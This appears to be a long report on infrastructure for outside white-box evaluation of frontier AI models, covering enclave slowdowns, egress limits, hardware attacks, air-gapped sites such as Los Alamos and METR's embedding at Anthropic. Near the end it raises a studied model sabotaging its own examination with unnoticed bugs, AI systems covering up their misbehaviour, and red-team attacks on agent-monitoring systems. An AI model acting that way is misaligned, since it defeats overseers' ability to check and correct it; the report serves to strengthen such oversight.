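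Every launch takes longer in an enclave. The GPU can't read the processor's encrypted memory, so instructions and data have to pass through a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. Verma and Drean found that the time the processor takes to issue one launch rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, and roughly doubled on an H200. Without a graph, 1,000 launches per token could add 19 milliseconds to every token on the B300. Using a graph makes the delay occur only a few times.

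McCann-Sayles and Verma published these timings:

| Set-up | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, CUDA graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| Plain vLLM, CUDA graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, CUDA graphs off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The table lists GLM-5.1's percentages separately, so the times in seconds seem to come from another model, which it doesn't name. The second row shows that vLLM-Lens itself adds little to the slowdown, because plain vLLM loses almost as much speed in the enclave when its graphs are off.

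The headline figure compares vLLM-Lens inside the enclave with vLLM-Lens outside it. The graphs are off in both cases, so the figure excludes the larger slowdown caused by turning them off. Compared with plain vLLM outside the enclave, the full set-up takes 4.9 times as long (2.168 seconds against 0.445). Turning the graphs off accounts for a factor of about 3.5, and the enclave for the remaining 1.4. McCann-Sayles and Verma give no times in seconds for GLM-5.1, so its total slowdown could be different.

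The UK institute found vLLM-Lens only about 20% slower than plain vLLM, probably because it generated 1,000 answers in one job. A large batch keeps the GPU busy for longer after each launch, so launch delays make up less of the total time. How much to adjust a time estimate for an enclave depends on which timings it is based on. A steering study estimated at 12 hours from vLLM-Lens timings would take about 16 hours in an enclave, because those timings already include the slowdown from losing the graphs. An estimate based on ordinary vLLM speeds leaves out that slowdown and could be wrong by a factor of five.

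Engineers could reduce the slowdown by turning off CUDA graphs only for the layers under study, which McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest as future work. IBM's vLLM Hook already works with CUDA graphs, so it might lose less speed in an enclave.

Tinfoil sells the platform, and its benchmarks mostly used one run per setting. But it published results unfavorable to its product, and these are among the most useful for planning.

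### Other costs of working inside

Without white-box tools, the slowdown from an enclave depends mainly on the software and on how many requests the GPUs process together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 3% for a mixture-of-experts model on eight well-configured GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports about 26% for vLLM on a B300. With the same software, the slowdown was only about 10% on a slower GPU, because a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting for encrypted transfers.

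Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with a version of vLLM not adapted to enclaves. The wait between tokens grew by 49% with 32 long requests at once and by 118% with a single short request. Researchers who try one prompt, look at the activations and try another would be close to this worst case, while an automated benchmark can run hundreds of prompts together.

Saving activations in bulk may also be slow. Goodfire's system for Kimi K2 used pinned memory, normally the fastest way to move data between a GPU and main memory. In an enclave on a B300, Verma and Drean found that pinned transfers to the GPU fell from 55.7 GB a second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary transfers fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. If transfers from the GPU slow down as much, a node could still save one layer of Kimi K2 at Goodfire's speed, which requires 0.2 GB a second. Saving all 61 layers requires 12 GB a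 second and might stall the model.

Models can also be trained inside an enclave. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 21% for full fine-tuning and 30 to 32% for LoRA, using models of 31 and 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs. LoRA loses more throughput because it does less arithmetic per step but still needs much of the same coordination. Verma and Drean also say they measured post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, but they don't give the result. A fine-tuning attack is therefore technically possible inside an enclave if the developer allows it.

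### Pour Demain's design for limited white-box access

The demonstration tested part of a larger proposal from Pour Demain, which wants evaluators to have more than black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. The later *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design that matches the one McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute to Pour Demain. An enclave holds the model, and a standard interface lets the evaluator take certain measurements without seeing the weights. A controlled egress pipeline limits how much the results could reveal about the model. The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently between the parties.

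McCann-Sayles and Verma list four functions of the interface:

| Function | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Capture activations | Train and run probes |
| Steer the model's representations | Suppress evaluation awareness, or test what a direction in the activations represents |
| Analyse expert routing | See which experts process a given input |
| Compute input gradients | Find which parts of a prompt drive the answer, or search for prompts that make the model fail |

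This would cover most of the work that the UK institute does with vLLM-Lens, and it adds input gradients. But these show only how the result would change if the prompt changed. Fine-tuning attacks need gradients for the weights, as does using influence functions to trace a behaviour to its training data. The list doesn't include weight gradients, so evaluators couldn't do either unless the developer added functions for them. They also couldn't edit or prune weights, since the interface is supposed to keep the raw parameters hidden. The lack of training access is a serious gap, because permission to train the model had the clearest support in the blind audits.

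Sparse autoencoders are a borderline case. An evaluator could capture the activations but would have to train the autoencoder inside the enclave, using code both sides had approved.

An egress limit would have to be large enough for research but too small for stealing the model's weights. If each study could export 100 MB, that would be enough for the activations to train a probe, which took up 58 MB in an earlier example. GLM-5.1's weights take up 744 GB at 8 bits, so smuggling them out would take more than 7,000 studies.

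But a volume limit doesn't protect small secrets. The length of a single activation vector reveals the width of the model's residual stream, and McCann-Sayles and Verma say that developers may regard even the size of the weight file as highly sensitive. The interface could hide the width by running the probe inside and returning only its score. This would suit an evaluator who already has a good probe but would slow down one who is still developing a probe. Results also contain text, which somebody may have to check for secrets before it leaves.

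*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave technology as ready for production but says the interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's work with GLM-5.1 is a first step, since it showed that an existing tool runs inside an enclave and included a version of the access controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that anyone has implemented.

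### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclave protections in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite published work on three of them, and the report on the 2024 pilot mentions a fourth:

- A side-channel attack infers secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory use.
- An active attack interferes with the enclave while it runs.
- Memory aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so that an attacker can reach protected data through the second address.
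- Fault injection disturbs the chip to make it produce useful errors.

Chip makers can often respond to a bug with new firmware, and the attestation report shows which version a machine runs, so users can reject old ones. A leak of a chip's secret keys would be worse, because whoever had them could sign false reports and persuade a developer to send its weights to an unprotected machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that users can choose which vendor's attestation to trust. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it also puts the audit's confidential data at greater risk, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves.

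The danger depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the evaluators host it, the developer has to worry that someone on site will spend months attacking the chips, and the evaluators have the same worry about their questions if the developer hosts it. The links between H200s are an additional weakness because they carry unencrypted data, including the activations in the GLM-5.1 set-up.

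The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. It advises customers to adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs. Irregular, a security company that has worked with Anthropic on enclaves, also describes them as one part of a system for protecting weights.

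Enclaves are worth putting in a guarded room because guards and cameras make physical attacks harder, and the enclave limits what an administrator inside the room can see. An air-gapped site couldn't contact the chip maker's online verification service, but the 2024 pilot's report says that anyone can run such a service. Staff could run their own and regularly bring in the maker's latest certificates and lists of revoked keys.

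### Models that need several nodes

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU and GLM-5.1 on one node, but a 16-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model needs at least two nodes, and full fine-tuning needs many more. The nodes would have to check each other's attestations and encrypt the data they exchange. vLLM doesn't encrypt its traffic between nodes, so an enclave on each machine wouldn't be enough. Trask and colleagues call encrypted clusters of many nodes their next milestone.

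Encrypting the traffic between nodes wouldn't hide its timing. Trask and colleagues' report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of communication between GPUs could leak information about a proprietary system. For example, regular bursts might reveal how many layers a model has. Engineers could disguise these patterns with dummy traffic, though this would slow the system somewhat.

Even within a node, an enclave slows a model more when the model is split across more GPUs. According to Verma and Drean, each exchange between B300 GPUs takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer in an enclave. In their test of Kimi K2.6 with a single request, the model ran at 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

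Some developers would also need different hardware. elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in late 2025. A developer whose software depends on such chips might have to adapt a model to NVIDIA GPUs before anyone could test it in an enclave.

### Exploring when both sides must approve the code

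Approving code is manageable for a fixed benchmark, because both sides can review one program and run it on thousands of questions. But in exploratory research, a researcher looks at one result, changes the program and runs it again, perhaps twenty times a day. At the 2024 pilot's pace of 27 minutes per run, twenty runs would take nine hours of preparation and approval, with staff from both organisations on the call throughout.

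The parties can approve a steering program once and let the researcher change the layer, strength and prompts within agreed limits without a new approval. Pour Demain's interface extends this to a set of operations approved in advance, and nnsight's intervention graphs could work the same way. The developer then no longer reviews each experiment and relies on the egress limit to protect the model.

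Researchers could combine the approved operations freely but couldn't easily go beyond them. For example, if the interface returned only the residual stream, a researcher who suspected that a model's attention patterns revealed deception would need a new function. Both sides would have to review the change, rebuild the software and approve its new hash before the researcher could test the idea.

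## Working offline: OpenAI models at Los Alamos and closed research environments

At an air-gapped site, the developer and the researchers don't have to agree on each program before it runs, because a program without a network connection can't send anything out. Researchers can change an experiment twenty times a day, but they can use only the software, data and helper models already inside. The best-documented case of a leading proprietary model at such a site is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, which runs OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer.

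### How o3 reached a classified network

OpenAI announced the agreement in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models on Venado. Researchers at three nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

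The weights arrived about four months later. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Carrying weights by hand is practical because even a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes only 2 TB, which fits on one small drive. It also avoids connecting the machine to anything.

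Venado has far more hardware than the model needs. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, and another 920 chips without GPUs. If each GPU has 96 GB of memory, the smaller size NVIDIA has sold, the GPUs have about 246 TB in total. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would fill less than 1% of that. Training all of its parameters with Adam would need about 170 of the chips, plus some for activations. So a machine of this size could run every kind of experiment described so far, if its owners had the software and OpenAI's permission. However, o3 shares the machine with physics simulations, and the public statements don't give the number of chips it uses.

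Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes the move as under way in mid-May, while Vox dates it to August. The laboratory announced on 28 August that o3 was running there and that the move had taken place "earlier this year".

The laboratory had always planned this move, but it disrupted other research. Scientists had first used o3 for many kinds of research, and Venado had also given universities access to computing on a scale they couldn't afford themselves. Vox reports that the move cut off a number of projects, which is one big reason the laboratory is getting two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, expects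 full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). A facility that plans to switch one machine between open and secret work should expect similar disruption.

It is unclear whether Venado has received a newer model. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) and *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) both refer only to "advanced reasoning models" on the machine. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that government users with an internet connection could use GPT-5.6 models through an approved version of ChatGPT by August 2026. If Venado still runs o3, its users are more than a year behind.

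### What the laboratories' scientists can do with it

Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone at the laboratories has studied o3's internals. Vox describes people using it from their desktop computers much as anyone uses ChatGPT. The laboratory's list of planned work includes the ageing of plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second could involve safety research, but the laboratory doesn't mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this is black-box access, even though the model's weights are on site.

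OpenAI also kept some control over how the laboratories use the model. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with its researchers who hold security clearances. A white-box facility would probably need similar staff to answer questions about a secret architecture, since these couldn't be discussed over the phone.

At least one leading developer has let a proprietary model's weights go to a guarded site it doesn't own, which settles one objection to a secure facility. It hasn't shown that it would let the people there read or change the weights, so a second objection remains open.

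The three laboratories do train their own models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype they trained together without pooling their data. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own documents, then sends the updated weights to the others. Software averages the copies into a single model, which is the starting point for the next round. The laboratories used two open-source programs, NVIDIA's NVFlare to coordinate the rounds and Meta's Torchtitan to train the model. Torchtitan also ran well on Livermore's El Capitan, which uses AMD chips.

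The prototype is meant to lead to regular training on classified data, and it shows that staff at such institutions have the technical ability to do white-box work. The three laboratories have the same owner, but their staff still needed a written agreement before they could exchange weights.

### Proprietary models sold for isolated sites

Los Alamos had a special arrangement, but ordinary customers can now buy something similar. Google sells Gemini as part of Google Distributed Cloud, a set of servers and software that it installs in the customer's building. One version works with no connection to Google or the internet, and Google made Gemini generally available on it in August 2025. Customers can send prompts through an API and get the model's answers, but they have no supported way to attach a hook or compute a gradient. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs is supposed to keep the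 weights hidden from the customer's administrators.

For this product, Google had to package a large model so that customers' staff can install it, update it from approved media and keep it running without remote help. A research facility could reuse much of that packaging, but it would have to replace the interface, which Google designed for customers who only want the model's answers.

Developers give up some control when a model goes offline, and OpenAI kept more of it in its deal with the Pentagon. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI serves the Pentagon's classified network only through the cloud, runs and can update the safety filters itself, and doesn't supply models without safety training. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits on use easier to enforce. Safety researchers often want the opposite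 terms, for instance so they can run fine-tuning attacks. An offline facility would have to replace the developer's live monitoring with something both sides accept, such as logs that stay on site for the developer's cleared staff to inspect.

Some arrangements are intermediate. In 2024, Sandia set up its own copy of ChatGPT in a closed-off part of Microsoft's cloud, which let employees ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to Sandia Lab News. This protects the questions from outsiders, but the model still runs on Microsoft's machines.

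### How much isolation the strongest attackers require

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual reference on this question, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and ordinary insiders, level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 (SL5) should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

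For SL5, RAND recommends that training, research and other work involving more direct access to the weights take place on completely isolated networks. This category includes white-box research. People who only want answers from the model could reach it through special hardware that never releases the weights.

RAND also recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave. If the only line out of a building carried one megabit per second, a one-page text summary would leave in a fraction of a second, while a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take 93 days. Someone should notice the line running at full capacity for that long. A narrow, monitored link could therefore be acceptable for some projects, though small secrets could still get out.

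RAND expected protection against the most capable attackers to take considerably more investment over several years. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security and AI specialists, has since been working on how a developer could reach that level. Equipment is only part of the expense, because at a fully isolated site every new library, every error message someone would normally look up, and every chart for a paper has to go through a person.

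In 2026 AI agents under test reached outside systems, so isolation now protects the outside world as well as the weights.

### What health research has already worked out

Medical researchers have dealt with the same inconvenience for years. A trusted research environment is a closed computer system where approved people analyse confidential records and can take away only results that staff have checked. Many of these environments in Britain follow the Five Safes, a framework of separate questions about the people, project, data, setting and outputs. Trusted research environments are usually remote desktops rather than guarded rooms, and few have a true air gap, but researchers inside them typically have no open internet access and can't copy text out.

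OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing patients' health records, goes further by never letting researchers browse them. They write their code outside, test it on made-up records in the same format, and submit it to run on the real ones.

The same method would suit a model facility. A visiting team could develop its probes on an open-weight model of similar design, using the facility's version of the inference server, and arrive with code that already works. If the developer won't reveal the architecture, it could supply a small model with the same layer types and random weights. Testing on this model would catch the mismatched dimensions and missing libraries that can use up the first week of a visit, though it wouldn't help anyone find a deceptive feature. A developer might regard even the layer types as secret, and then the team would have to do this work inside the facility.

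Two projects have extended such environments to supercomputers. One is CITADEL, a framework that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built so that researchers could analyse protected health data on Summit, then one of the world's fastest machines. It allows confidential work on a computer that also serves open science. Los Alamos avoided sharing a machine between the two by moving the whole machine.

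Britain's FRIDGE project connects existing research environments to two national AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. It is designed to extend an environment's rules to a sealed-off part of the supercomputer. A researcher stays inside the environment and sends a job to that part. The results return to the environment, where the usual checks apply before release.

FRIDGE also has to run on two kinds of hardware. Isambard-AI uses the same NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips as Venado, while Dawn uses Intel GPUs, which can't run code written for NVIDIA GPUs. Grace Hopper's CPU is an Arm design, and many research packages come precompiled only for Intel and AMD CPUs. Someone has to compile those packages for Arm, and it is much easier to discover this before the machine is disconnected.

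Both projects protect data from the people who analyse it, on machines whose operators everyone trusts. A developer's requirements are harder to meet because it may distrust the operators too. Keeping a secret model on a supercomputer shared with hundreds of other people is also riskier than keeping it on a few nodes in a locked room.

### Getting software in

A researcher with an internet connection installs a package with one command, which quietly downloads dozens of others. An offline site has to assemble the whole set in advance. The process usually goes like this:

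1. On a connected computer, a program works out every package the software needs, for the exact processor and operating system inside, and records each version with its hash.
2. Staff download the files and scan them for malware and known vulnerabilities.
3. They carry the files in on a drive, or send them through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction.
4. Inside, they check the hashes again and add the files to a local mirror, which works like the public package index. The researcher's usual command then works normally.

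The main obstacle to copying Python's public package index into a closed environment is reviewing the packages, not storing them. A complete copy takes tens of terabytes, about as much as the activations Goodfire saved from one layer of Kimi K2. But it contains hundreds of thousands of projects, too many to review, and some are malicious. Some research environments therefore allow any package for work with less sensitive data and only approved packages for the most sensitive. A site can also wait a week or two before importing a new release, because other users often discover a malicious package within days.

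Scanners miss some malicious packages. An air gap stops such a package from contacting its author, but the package can still alter results or hide stolen data in a file that a researcher later takes out. Model files in some older formats can also run code when opened, so a facility should accept helper models only in formats that store plain numbers.

Version conflicts probably waste more time than malware does. A developer might bring in a model with a new kind of attention layer that the facility's copy of vLLM doesn't support. A newer vLLM would need a newer PyTorch, built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs. That may require a new driver on every node. vLLM-Lens may also stop working, because it hooks into vLLM's internal code. One new model can therefore force staff to replace all of this software, and researchers with a study in progress must then keep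 using the old versions or repeat their baseline measurements.

Containers, which package a program together with its libraries, solve most of this. The facility can keep several containers side by side, and each team can choose one. The driver is the exception because all containers on a node share it. Newer drivers generally run software built for older versions of CUDA, so it makes sense to install the newest driver the hardware supports before a long project begins.

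A facility can reduce the remaining delays by importing a tested bundle of packages on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, and keeping a faster route for a single missing package. Without the faster route, a visitor on a two-week stay who forgot one library might have to rewrite part of the experiment.

### Checking what goes out

Health research environments have trained staff who check results before release. In OpenSAFELY, two checkers review each release. They look mainly for small numbers, since a table that shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town may identify that person. Researchers can round the counts or merge categories, then submit the table again.

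Those rules don't transfer directly to AI models. A small number in a table of probe scores reveals nothing about the weights, but even a vector's length can be a secret. A facility needs its own rules, and they depend on whether a person can understand the file:

| What a researcher wants to take out | What a checker can do |
|---|---|
| A chart, or a table of accuracy scores | Read it in minutes and round off unneeded decimal places |
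| Written notes and conclusions | Read them, with help from somebody who knows the developer's secrets |
| A few transcripts of the model's answers | Read them for dangerous content; hidden data is harder to rule out |
| Analysis code | Compare it with the version that came in and read the changes |
| A probe or steering vector | Confirm the size and format, and perhaps repeat the training to see that the numbers match |
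| Saved activations, or an adapter from fine-tuning | Very little; these files should normally stay inside |

The second row is a problem because only the developer's staff know everything that counts as secret, but a developer that approves every release could delay an embarrassing one. The two sides could agree beforehand on a written list of protected facts and have an independent checker apply it, with a deadline for objections.

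Health researchers have also had to decide how to release trained models, because a model can memorise the records it learned from. GRAIMATTER, a British project, produced guidelines for releasing such models from research environments, and a related project, SACRO, built tools that automate part of the review. A probe is much smaller than most medical models and can hold little stolen data. But a hundred probes exported in a day can hold more, so a limit should apply to the total amount a team exports.

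Checking releases takes a lot of staff time. If ten researchers each submit two releases a day, and two people each spend 15 minutes on every release, the work takes ten staff-hours a day. At a small site, this could require more people than running the computers does. Researchers can help by keeping intermediate results inside and requesting a release only when a study is finished. This is easy if everyone who needs to discuss the results is allowed into the building, but much harder if half the team works elsewhere.

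### Coding agents behind the air gap

By 2026 many researchers used coding agents to write most of their code. A coding agent is a language model with permission to read files, write programs, run them and correct the errors. The usual products send the researcher's code to the vendor's servers, so they don't work behind an air gap.

Government scientists' demand for OpenAI's tools appears to be high. The company promised $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities, or about $2,000 each. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". He was talking about a chat model on an isolated machine, so people evidently find even that limited setup useful.

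It is harder to estimate how much a researcher loses without an agent. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. But agents have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. That made the benefit difficult to measure, and it suggests that a facility with no agents would have trouble attracting visitors.

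The loss is probably larger for white-box research than for those programmers' tasks. A visitor to a facility often works with unfamiliar code, such as the internals of an inference server, and may have only a few weeks. A weaker agent could still write routine scripts and plots, but it would be less reliable at working out why a hook returns the wrong layer on the second of two nodes. In that kind of debugging, a subtle mistake can produce a false result without an error message.

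A facility therefore has to host its own agent. The software around the model is lightweight, and good open-source versions exist. Scientists at several US laboratories already use open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI on Argonne National Laboratory's own machines (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Argonne's service isn't isolated, but an offline site could run the same kind of service and connect its coding agent to it.

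The model behind the agent needs real hardware:

| Model for the coding agent | Size at 4 bits | H200 nodes | Memory left for users' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.9 TB | 1 | 0.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 2 | 0.9 TB |

If the model under study takes two nodes, adding a strong coding agent could increase the number of GPUs by 50 to 100%. Agents also read far more text than people in a chat do, including whole files and long error logs, so several agents working at once could exhaust the 0.2 TB in the first row.

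An offline agent also can't search the web for help with an unfamiliar error, as online agents often do. Staff should copy in the documentation and source code of every installed program, along with the relevant research papers. These take little space and also help the human researchers.

A separate model from another developer is safer than the protected model for writing probes and analysing results, even if it is somewhat weaker. The researchers may be studying whether the protected model deceives people or hides its abilities. If that model does the coding and analysis, it could interfere with its own examination, perhaps by introducing a bug that nobody notices. Using it as the coding agent would save the extra nodes, since several people can share one copy, and it may well be the best programmer at the facility.

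Whichever model the facility chooses, the agent should run under its own account, with no permission to open the weight file or to submit anything for release. The agent may run hundreds of commands an hour, so nobody will read them all as they happen.

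## Working inside the developer: METR at Anthropic

A developer's own offices already have most of what an offline site must import or build: a running model, software that supports it and working coding agents. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR had moved into its offices. They have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Press accounts of the terms don't specify whether METR's staff can read or change the weights and activations of a Claude model.

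Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic lets outside evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

### Three tiers of evaluators

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. METR is the only one in the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

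| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | None reported |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

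These tiers are based on how much an evaluator may learn and publish, whereas AL1 to AL3 cover technical permissions such as fine-tuning. An evaluator in the top tier might be allowed to read confidential incident reports but be unable to save any activations.

### Whether METR can see the architecture

Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts information about the model's architecture. CNA's Reuters story lists the architecture as off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. A different Reuters version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions "certain model architecture details" only as something Anthropic can redact from METR's publications.

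Anthropic's terms mostly support the first version. As Infobae quotes them, staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in those three categories. Architecture is excluded by default, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details of it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The company is cautious because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic can apparently also redact what METR learns about architecture. METR's statement doesn't resolve the matter, since it promised only that its report would describe the scope, access and limits of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

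This restriction matters more for white-box research than for reviewing documents, because most white-box tools reveal the architecture as soon as they work:

| Work | What a researcher would learn about the architecture |
|---|---|
| Chatting with the model, or searching its training data | Little or nothing |
| Reading the score of a probe that somebody else installed | Very little |
| Saving or steering the residual stream | Its width and, after trying a few layer numbers, how many layers the model has |
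| Recording which experts process each token | How many experts there are and how many are active |
| Computing gradients for the weights | The shape of every weight matrix within reach |

With the last three, a researcher could calculate the approximate size of the whole model.

Anthropic could approve METR to see these details, hide them behind a restricted interface like the one Pour Demain proposes for enclaves, or have its own staff run the experiments and pass on the results. If staff ran them, METR would have to rely on their choice of layer, prompts and controls. Those choices can determine the result, as the control vectors apparently did when the UK institute steered GLM-5.

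### Experiments, or documents and interviews

CNA and Clubic both describe the terms, but neither mentions a compute allowance or experiments on weights or activations. On the public evidence, this part of the arrangement is undisclosed.

METR may be able to do such experiments, because its tools are supposed to match those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic's safety testing has included white-box work, such as suppressing a vector for evaluation awareness in a Claude model. But a risk-assessment team might get such results from interpretability colleagues instead of running the experiments itself, in which case METR's equivalent access would consist mainly of documents, transcripts and conversations.

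Anthropic's earlier description of the role also sounds more like observation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak to employees. The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information these evaluators should have.

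METR had apparently not published a report from the embedded team by late November. Its large study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November but belongs to a separate project. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the work on that study began well before the embedded arrangement. He says METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing, and interviews with researchers.

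METR spent about 11 weeks on this material. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also used informal Slack polls, in which employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. An outside team can therefore produce important findings about a developer without examining a model's internals. But these findings are about the speed of research, and benchmark scores and polls can't show whether a model is concealing a goal.

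A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of that report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deep access to documents was evidently enough for METR to disagree with Anthropic on a substantive point.

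METR has also done hands-on work inside developers. According to its list of publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. These exercises tested the systems around the model, which is hard to do anywhere else because a copy of the weights in a guarded room wouldn't include the developer's monitoring.

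### What the developer's systems save

If METR can use Anthropic's research tools, it avoids most of the preparation an outside facility needs. Anthropic's researchers already have inference and training code that works with the model's secret architecture.

The interpretability tools would be even harder to replace. For example, an embedded researcher who could use an existing cross-layer transcoder would avoid a training run too large for a small facility, and could spend the time testing whether Anthropic has interpreted its features correctly.

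An embedded team can also study training data more easily, because it might be able to use the company's existing indexes instead of waiting weeks for a new one.

Working inside also gives researchers a chance to act before the developer deletes its checkpoints. An embedded evaluator who sees a worrying change halfway through training could ask the company to keep the checkpoints from before and after it, and ask the engineers what they changed that day.

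Finally, the researchers could save activations in bulk and train an SAE on them without any data leaving the developer's network. This also benefits METR, which would rather not guard such material itself. METR reported two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer might still prefer that evaluators keep everything on company laptops.

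### Depending on the host

An evaluator who uses the developer's tools has to trust that they show the right model and all of the relevant data. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. The Indian Express, carrying another Reuters report, says the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

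In defence of embedding, they did notice, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Researchers who spend months at a company should be better at spotting missing data than two-day visitors. Embedded researchers could also test the tools, for example by training a harmless quirk into a small model and checking that the developer's probes and SAEs detect it, or by comparing a sample of saved activations with ones they compute themselves.

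Tools can also mislead an honest developer. METR argued in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore treat observability tools as security-critical. An embedded team faces a similar problem, because a guest at Anthropic may have no coding agent except Claude and would then be using Claude to write the code that examines Claude.

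Access to GPUs also depends on the host. A steering study would use very few of a large developer's GPUs, but a fine-tuning attack with reinforcement learning could need hundreds, and METR would be competing for them with the company's own researchers, who would want them for the next model. If no allowance had been agreed, the developer could delay an awkward experiment indefinitely by giving it low priority, without having to refuse it.

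The developer may also see what the evaluators are looking for. Before the announcement, AI companies and evaluators discussed safeguards that included having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, according to The Indian Express. An observer could protect trade secrets, but would raise the same problem as the newspapers' searches on OpenAI's machines.

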